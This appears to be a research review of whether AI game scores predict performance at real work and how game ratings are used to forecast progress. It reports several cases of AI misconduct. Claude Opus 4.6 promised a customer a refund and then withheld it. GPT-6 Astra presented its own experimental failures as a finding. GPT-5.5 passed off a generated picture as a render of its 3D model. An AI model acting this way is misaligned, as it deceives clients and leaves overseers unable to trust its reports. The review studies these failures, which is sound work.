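| A high game score predicts success elsewhere | Compare game scores with other results across many systems |

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a training method can carry over to other games even when the trained system doesn't. DeepMind used the same method to master chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network, and the chess network can't play Go. A game score can also predict results on other tasks when no skill carries over, because general training may improve both.

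### Training language models on games

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the responses that earned rewards more likely. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, Hu and colleagues used this method to train two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one on *Sokoban* with a 6 by 6 board and the other on a tiny *Tetris* with a 4 by 4 board and two kinds of block. They compared the trained copies only with the untrained model.

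| Test | Untrained | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6 by 6 | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| *Tetris*, one kind of block | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), in text | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| WebShop (finding products in a simulated shop) | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
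| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

The *Sokoban* copy's score tripled on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld but didn't improve on the text version, though it had plenty of room to. Better planning should have raised both scores, so the copy may mainly have learned to read grids. The WebShop gain is harder to interpret because the tests used the same prompt format as the training, and practice with that format could have helped.

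The copy trained on *Sokoban* improved more on WebShop and two-dimensional Blocksworld than the copy trained on *Tetris*, even though it gained only 13 points at *Sokoban* and the *Tetris* copy gained 40 at *Tetris*. Two copies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a bigger gain in game score doesn't always come with a bigger gain outside the game.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The reward depended only on who won. They tested whether the skill carried over to six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of harder general questions. A comparison group learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

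| Starting model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step, and gained only 1.4 to 2 points. Game training may therefore have given the base models much of what ordinary further training would have.

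Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that played at random collapsed. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, but its gains on the outside tests levelled off. They conclude that the opponent has to keep improving. They didn't train any models on other tasks, so their results can't show that games work better than other tasks with suitable rewards.

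*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. In *Snake*, the model saw a position and had to name the best and worst next moves. In *Rotation*, it had to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

| Outside tests | Untrained | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
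| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |

Their control condition is better than those in the other two experiments. They trained another copy on *Snake* but rewarded it for matching randomly chosen moves. On the first three groups of tests, it averaged 49.4%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% for a copy trained with proper *Snake* rewards. The improvement therefore depended on rewarding good play, not just on going through the training procedure.

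About 70% of the total gain from *Snake* training on these tests came from the scenes of blocks. Three models that other researchers trained on conventional reasoning problems, including one trained on mathematics, scored 79% to 83% on the same scenes, so a model evidently doesn't need games to improve at them. On mathematics with images, *Snake* training added only 1.7 points.

Xie and colleagues also tested the model on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra 998 points came from *Ms. Pacman*, and its *Breakout* score fell from 9 to 0.

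### Repeating the experiments

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retrained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's published code as a comparison for its own method. The average across the same eight outside tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points instead of the original 10.5, which supports a real but smaller benefit. Half of the gain came from one mathematics test, Minerva Math, where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. On two tests taken from American mathematics competitions, the score stayed at 10% on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC 2023, a difference of two questions out of 40.

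Their own method raised the average to 43.3%, but it used GPT-4 to read the games and reward reasoning that seemed abstract or that developed from turn to turn. The model was learning from GPT-4's judgement as well as from play, so the extra gain can't be credited to the games alone.

Another experiment trained the same base model on reasoning taken from searches of game positions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and that its win rate at unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. It also reports that the benefit depended on the model and its settings.

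Other researchers have trained language models to play chess. *ChessArena* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest players in its chess tests, first to imitate chess discussions and games and then with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length, so SPIRAL's results for models with earlier training suggest that its gains outside chess would be small.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, struggled to teach language models chess. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A separate chess network graded each move, so even a second-best move earned some reward. All three models stalled at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, while chess programs rated 1800 solve about 66%. Hwang and colleagues blame this plateau on missing chess knowledge. Before training,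 none of the models could work out the position after a few legal moves. The result shows that reinforcement learning on a game may fail to teach the game. They report no tests outside chess, so it doesn't show whether chess skill carries over.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) got past that limit by using different training data. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess better than the leading open reasoning models. But when they trained it to predict the best move before reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning led it to write reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. A model like that could get better at chess without gaining any reasoning it could use elsewhere. Training on sequences of several moves instead gave similar strength and kept the reasoning consistent with the moves.

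### Abilities the model already had

Game training may bring out abilities a model already had instead of teaching it new ones. A base model might be able to solve a problem but often go off topic, put its answer in the wrong format or fail to finish. Any training that rewards careful, complete answers could raise its mathematics score.

Some of SPIRAL's results fit this explanation. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average from 34.0% to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games, yet a game with three cards seems unlikely to teach much mathematics. Across six different games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of matches on average, and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%.

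Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned ways of reasoning from the games. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures show that the model used the same kinds of reasoning in games and mathematics, but not that it learned them from the games, since a base model's training data already includes many mathematical arguments that consider cases one by one.

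One way to look for existing ability is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − 0.95^64 = 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies this test to 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training could add a modest amount of new reasoning ability.

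Reinforcement learning may also change little of what a model writes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in the main SPIRAL experiment, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The untrained model could already write most of the text, although the few choices it got wrong may have been the difficult ones.

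*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found significant gains in mathematics from training on one or a few problems, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often improves base models substantially but that ordinary instruction tuning usually improves them more, so a base model is easy to improve on.

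*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) looks inside small models trained on a simple board game. It distinguishes facts about the board, such as which squares are full, from strategic ideas, such as a fork, which creates two threats at once. It concludes that the models became better at using information already in front of them, but not at reasoning beyond it.

In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning let models solve problems they couldn't solve before in 128 attempts, but only when the original training had covered the task lightly and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Standard mathematics doesn't meet the first condition, since training text is full of it. So if games improve a model's mathematics, they are more likely to be drawing out existing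 ability than adding new ability. A new kind of puzzle, though, might require the model to learn something new.

### What a control group can show

To test this explanation, researchers need a comparison group that trains on something other than games, with the same starting model, training method and amount of practice. If both groups improve equally on the outside tests, training on games had no special benefit. If the game group improves more, and also solves problems that the starting model can't solve in many attempts, the model probably learned something from the games.

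In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. Every copy then had three attempts at each of the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which includes algebra, geometry and puzzles.

| Training | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | – |
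| Code | 58.98% | 2.94 points |
| Mathematics | 62.29% | 6.25 points |
| Games | 63.48% | 7.44 points |

The game group improved by 7.44 points, but not all of that gain can be credited to playing games, because the control group trained on mathematics improved 84% as much. The game group's lead was only 1.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts only for the choice of problems and the variation in the model's answers. Each group had a single training run, and luck in training could easily produce a gap of that size.

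The lead also depended on the test settings. The mathematics group did better when Creus Castanyer and colleagues allowed only short answers. It was also slightly but not significantly ahead when they counted a problem as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

Much of the improvement over the untrained model may have come from finishing more answers. The share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5% after game training, and the average answer became about a third shorter. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that finishing more answers can't by itself explain the differences between the groups, because mathematics and code training also reduced the number of cut-off answers.

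Game training made no clear difference on harder tests. The score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two sets of real software problems, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Neither of these two changes was statistically significant. Someone who wants a better coding model therefore has little reason to train it on these games.

Mathematics training may also teach reasoning, so it isn't a neutral control. A fourth group could practise giving complete answers in the right format on very easy questions. If that group also gained 6 or 7 points, the games and the mathematics probably both brought out abilities the models already had.

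### Chess lessons in schools

Research on chess in schools has had the same problem with control groups. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies in 2016 and found that pupils who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other pupils on school and cognitive tests. However, most of the studies had no active control group (pupils who did some other new activity), so the gains might have come from the extra attention or the excitement of a new subject.

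Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments with active control groups, published in 2017. In one, they divided 233 pupils between 25 hours of chess, lessons in checkers, and ordinary school. The groups did not differ significantly in solving mathematics problems. The other experiment, which had 52 pupils and used Go instead of checkers, also found no significant difference. Small benefits remain possible, but a larger trial in 100 English primary schools found no gain in mathematics a year after the chess lessons.

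These results show that a gain over pupils who did nothing new can disappear in a fairer comparison. Language models learn very differently from children, so the results don't show whether games help these models.

### Reusing AlphaZero's methods

Methods developed for games have had clearer success outside them. AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. The network then learns from the moves the search selected and from the final results, which improves the next search.

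In 2022 DeepMind used this cycle in AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simple array corresponding to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

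AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of network, search and learning from its own play, but DeepMind had to add a good deal. The game can have more than a trillion possible moves, so the search considers only a sample. The network needed a new design for processing the arrays. DeepMind also made practice problems with known solutions by adding simple pieces together. For 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice.

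AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applies the same cycle to mathematical proofs. A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a step written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Self-play in chess always supplies an opponent of the right strength, but a proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems to practise on. DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof's own network first learned from code, mathematical text and human proofs. For the hardest problems, the system also generated variations of the problem and practised on them.

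AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard, though some solutions took much longer than the contest allows.

These successes support Shannon's hope that work on chess would help with more important problems. Games gave DeepMind an easy way to test the method, with clear rules and results, before it tried harder problems. But AlphaZero's chess rating couldn't have shown that the method would be useful beyond games. In 2018 Felten put AlphaZero only about 100 Elo points above Stockfish, and that gap doesn't show which program's methods would help with matrices or proofs. AlphaZero's success at three games with the same method was better evidence, because it showed that the method didn't depend on expert knowledge of one game.

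DeepMind built AlphaTensor's game from the problem it wanted to solve, matrix multiplication. The number of moves in the game is the number of multiplications in the algorithm, so a better score is a better result, whereas a chess rating has no such connection to matrix multiplication.

Famous successes also don't show how often game methods carry over, because failed attempts get less attention. A fair test would count the failures and compare each success with other methods for the same problem. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved on several of AlphaTensor's results with a quite different method, which uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the better versions.

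## Comparing game scores with results at real work

Unlike AlphaTensor's score, most game scores need an outside check. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn, which ranks players of its puzzle games by speed and tells some of them they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. To check this properly, someone would have to define what running a company well means, then compare people's puzzle times with how well they do it.

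### Four outcomes to check against

Paid work is the most direct test of whether an AI system could replace a hired worker. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects by professional freelancers, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how an AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most reviewers think the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

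The index leaves out projects that need physical labour, direct contact with the client or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. An agent that does 90% of a project gets no credit, although it may have saved a person most of the effort. Reviewers can also miss faults. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a researcher's second review of an AI deliverable based on the card game *Slay the Spire*. The researcher found moderate problems they had missed when first scoring the work, including some that only an experienced player might notice. The researcher's impression is that AI work often looks good at first but worse on closer examination, while first impressions of human work are more reliable.

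A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps a person who stays in charge. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to those developers and the tools of early 2025. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI.

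Usage records are easier to collect, but they have no comparison group. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic lowered its forecasts after estimating how often its model Claude failed. Anthropic based the estimate on a million conversations and a million transcripts of use through other software, all from November 2025.

An advantage of measuring money earned is that buyers decide what the work is worth, but a few large contracts can dominate the total. The average RLI project is worth $633, more than three times the median. Profit also depends on what the AI costs to run. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing per project, while half the projects had cost the client $200 or less.

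Harm matters most for safety, but it is a poor measure because serious harm is rare, and a dangerous system may cause none if its developer restricts access to it. Testers also want a warning before harm happens. Epoch AI gives a reason to look at games here: a system that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly might acquire a dangerous ability after its release, even if earlier tests found none.

The real-world outcome used to check a game score therefore has to measure the ability being claimed. If the claim is that a model can do unfamiliar work on its own, the best available check is probably the share of paid projects it completes acceptably.

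### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the Provider Adapter, the harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. On RLI, the November 2026 table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists automation rates of 20.8% for Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 50 and 99 of the 240 projects. That difference is far too large to be luck in the choice of projects. The table also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Scale Labs' own leaderboard has the same scores for those two models and Astra. These three models are too close to rank with confidence, because each score has a margin of error of about five points.

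ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, has results on both tests, so there are three models to compare.

| Model | Games, standard harness | Games, Provider Adapter | Paid projects (RLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 41.3% |

With the standard harness, the models rank in the same order on the games as on the paid projects. With the adapter, Astra scores two points higher than Fable on the games, so the rankings differ, but both scores are so close to 100% that the difference means little.

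The agreement with the standard harness is weak evidence too. Three models have six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them the same way one time in six. Sorting the models by release date gives the same order. The Decoder reports that in July ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at about 20% on the games. If that figure applies to Fable 5, which had an automation rate of 15.8%, then a fourth model fits the order, but it also fits the release order.

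It would be more informative to compare models where the newer one has the lower game score. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2 and scored 11 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon came out six weeks after Astra and scored 13 points lower than Astra with the standard harness. If these newer models also did worse than the older ones on RLI, game scores would have predicted something that release dates didn't. Anthropic's table has no RLI result for Astra or Argon.

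Test conditions also differ in evaluations of real work. The Center for AI Safety runs each developer's models in that developer's own coding tool, and it allowed Fable 5 three times the usual budget because Fable's prices are higher. A client might well use the models this way, but the results reflect the combination of model, tool and budget.

### Different levels, same order

A model can score much higher on games than on paid work even if games are a perfect proxy for that work, because the work may be harder. Suppose a single ability governs both, and scores follow the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 0.1. If the game has a difficulty of 120 and the work has a difficulty of 180, a model with an ability of 167 would score 99.1% on the game and 21% on the work.

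| Model's capability | Game score | Work score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| 170 | 99.3% | 26.9% |

The same model comes first on both tests, although scores on the two tests are at very different levels. Its work score is more than twice the other model's, but its game score is only one point higher, a gap that luck could easily reverse. Luck may also explain why Fable 5.2 did slightly worse than Astra with the adapter but completed twice as many projects.

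A proxy can rank models well and still overstate how good they are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge as a possible replacement for RLI's human reviewers, and tuned it on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

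The judge struggled partly because checking the work takes professional skill. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture that was supposed to show that model, but which it had made with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software. The example is also a reason not to convert game scores into success rates at work, because a conversion that fits older AI models may fail on newer ones.

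A percentage can mislead even when the test consists of real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

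*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported this result alongside one from *Slay the Spire*, where the best models had gone in six months from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models didn't meet the employee standard either. A 90% win rate is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to matching an employee, but the game could still be a good guide to which model is better at real work.

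### When the orders disagree

When a game and a test of real work rank models in different orders, the difference is harder to explain away. If one ability determined the results of both, the model that did better on one would also do better on the other, apart from luck and differences in test conditions.

Game scores and work results may really conflict for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon's rating on Google's Game Arena is 68 points higher, so it should take about 60% of the points in games between the two. It is also about a point ahead on ARC-AGI-3. In Anthropic's table, however, Fable leads on six of the seven tests that have scores for both models, including tests of software engineering, scientific research and office assignments (AA-Briefcase). Carbon leads only on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

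Anthropic chose the tests in its table, and the test OpenAI chose favours OpenAI's model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, for about 5% of the cost. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because a different model had replaced Fable on the other nine.

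No game could rank AI models in the same order as every kind of work, because the order changes from one kind to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on the scale for software engineering, 164 to 167. Even a single test can rank models differently depending on how it is scored. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the marking scheme and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus has the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785.

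A single reversal is therefore weak evidence against a game. Reversals across many pairs of models would be much stronger evidence if they were larger than the margin of error and occurred on the kind of work the game is supposed to predict.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The start-up Andon Labs has tested language models at running a small shop, both in a simulation and in real life. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described the simulation in their 2025 paper *Vending-Bench*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine over months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is the value of its cash and unsold goods at the end. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished with about $1,570 on average, while a person who made one attempt finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $300.

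In spring 2025, the same model ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. People from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

The gain in the simulation and the loss in the office are compatible, because the real shop was a single run and lost a smaller share of its money than the worst simulated run. The causes of failure are more informative than these totals.

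In the simulation, models often lost track of the business. They assumed orders had arrived when they hadn't, then got sidetracked instead of checking. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Something similar happened at the real shop, when Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

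Other failures in the office had no counterpart in the simulation. Staff talked Claude into discounts and free items. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. How much the simulated customers bought depended on the price, the day and the weather, and they never haggled. The simulation therefore tested whether a model could keep track of a business over a long time, but not whether it could refuse a customer.

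Later in 2025 Anthropic put newer Claude models in charge and gave them better tools for tracking stock and costs, and most of the loss-making weeks stopped. The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because the tools changed too. People could still talk the models into bad deals. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away much of its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

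A score measured in money can also reward bad conduct. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record on a later version of the simulation, and that it had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Unlike a real customer, a simulated one can't sue the shop or warn other people about it.

### What games leave out

In his 2017 essay *AlphaGo, in Context*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the features that made Go convenient for AI. Both players see the whole position. The rules are fixed and involve no chance. A program can simulate any move perfectly, because the simulator is the game itself. The result is clear and comes quickly, so the program can learn from millions of games. Games are also fairly short, the choice of moves is limited, and the program can learn from large collections of human games.

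ARC-AGI-3 takes away some of these conveniences, and a real shop takes away nearly all of them.

| Feature | Go | ARC-AGI-3 | A real shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes | The player sees the grid but not the rules | No |
| Fixed rules without chance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perfect simulator | Yes | No, the player has to work out the rules | No |
| Clear and quick result | Yes | Yes | Profits take weeks to judge |

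ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are tightly bounded and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

Karpathy's list also helps to predict which work AI will do well. Coding is more like Go than graphic design is, because a programmer can run code and see at once whether it passes a test. As this would predict, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

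Many failures at paid work have no equivalent in a game. Scale Labs analysed the projects that earlier agents had failed and found that 45.6% had work of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt files, though a project could have more than one fault. Game software accepts only legal moves and shows when a level is complete, whereas a freelancer has to decide when the work is finished and whether it is good enough.

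The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on the projects stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. AI could finish some coding and digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but it failed at some jobs a person could do quickly, including playtesting a real-time game.

Epoch AI defends games by arguing that working something out from scratch is much the same in a game as in a new job. It tests this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card game. Early models hardly improved with repeated play. Epoch reports that leading models have averaged above the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra, but playing at a higher level isn't the same as learning from practice. RLI can't properly test Epoch's argument either, because every project is a one-off. The right test would check whether the models that learn a game fastest also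 improve fastest over several weeks in the same job.

### Why the check is hard to carry out

Few models have results on both games and real work. Experts have to grade each Remote Labor Index (RLI) project by hand, which is slow and expensive, so the researchers can't test every new model. Outside checks on the index are also incomplete, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels it "Not enough info".

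Some results also arrive late. Project Vend took a month to produce one result for one model. METR's researcher found the hidden problems in the *Slay the Spire* deliverable in July, more than four months after publishing the original score. RLI avoids such delays by excluding work that takes a long time to judge, so it can't measure that kind of work.

The systems have often changed by the time results are in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so most of a year-long trial of the older model would have taken place after people had stopped using it. Test methods change as well. RLI's first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By the time Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety had raised the usual limit to $50, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The rise from 2.5% at launch therefore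 reflects better software and bigger budgets as well as better models.

The tasks can change too. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but if testers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, scores can stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

Once customers care about a score, developers have a reason to train for it. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the SAT, the American university entrance test. Scale keeps 230 of RLI's 240 projects private, but a developer could still commission similar ones and train on them. That would distort RLI scores less than game scores, because a model that improves at similar projects is improving at work people pay for, while practice on coloured grids may not help with anything else. The danger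 for RLI is that models could learn to pass a reviewer's first inspection while leaving faults that the client finds later.

A better check would compare several models released within a few months of each other, with each version fixed, on games and paid projects run at the same time. The projects should be new, and reviewers should re-examine a sample of the accepted work several months later.

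## Forecasting AI progress from game ratings

Game results have dates, so people use them to forecast AI progress as well as to compare systems. Chess is the usual example because its records go back further than those for most other AI abilities. A forecaster who extrapolates from past ratings has to judge how regular progress has been and what a future rating would mean for people.

### Measuring a jump in years

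AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend. Suppose the best chess program has been gaining 50 Elo points a year and then gains 250 in one year. It would have gained 50 anyway, so the other 200 points put it four years ahead.

AI Impacts applied this measure to the top rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress and found none. The 2008 jump equaled four years.

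Even that overstates how much the programs improved, because the jump came from both a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, and the testers' switch to faster computers, which was worth about 120 points. At 50 points a year, the faster computers added the equivalent of 2.4 years of progress, and the timing of that gain depended on when the testers upgraded.

The data end before chess engines adopted neural networks on a large scale. A forum post, *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, extends the record to 2021 using different ratings. On a single processor, the top rating rose by 46 points in 2019, 125 in 2020, when Stockfish 12 took the lead, and 55 in 2021. The 2020 gain was 1.5 years ahead of a trend of 50 points a year. On four processors, the gains were 0, 105 and 11 points, for a three-year total of 116, which is below the 150 points expected from the trend.

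### One jump on four scales

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the scale. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year for ten years and 250 in the eleventh. Four forecasters plot its progress, each on a different scale, and draw a straight line from the start to the end of year ten.

| Scale | Average yearly gain, years 1–10 | Gain in year 11 | Years ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 50 | 250 | 4 |
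| Strength, starting at 1 | 1.7 | 57 | 33 |
| Score against a fixed opponent that started 500 points ahead | 4.5 percentage points | 30.8 percentage points | 6 |
| Score against a fixed opponent that started level | 4.5 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points | None |

All four describe the same games, but only the forecaster who uses strength finds a major jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. The one who uses an opponent that started at the same level finds slightly less progress than expected that year.

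The forecasters disagree because they assume different trends. At a steady 50 points a year, the program would have reached its new level in year 15, whichever scale someone uses to describe it. If all four forecasters extended that trend, they would all find a jump of four years.

Past data can help choose between the trends. The program's strength rose far more in the tenth year than in the first, so a straight line is clearly wrong on that scale. AI Impacts assumed a straight line in Elo, which is reasonable for chess because ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for decades. With only a few years of data, straight lines on two scales may fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

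### Using games to study algorithms

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used game ratings to help estimate how fast AI might improve once its intelligence depended on better algorithms. She looked at how algorithms had improved in six areas, including game playing, factoring large numbers and machine learning.

Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone a year over three decades. (A one-stone gap in skill is one that the weaker player can make up for by starting with one extra stone on the board.) Chess progress had been smooth from year to year since the 1960s, except in the five years before the report, which include the 2008 jump.

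Grace estimated how much of the improvement came from faster computers and attributed the rest to software. Hardware seemed to account for about half in both games, although the chess estimates were very noisy. A forecast based on the full 50 points a year therefore assumes that computers will keep getting faster. If they stopped getting faster and software continued to add 25 points a year, a program would need 12 years instead of 6 to close a 300-point gap.

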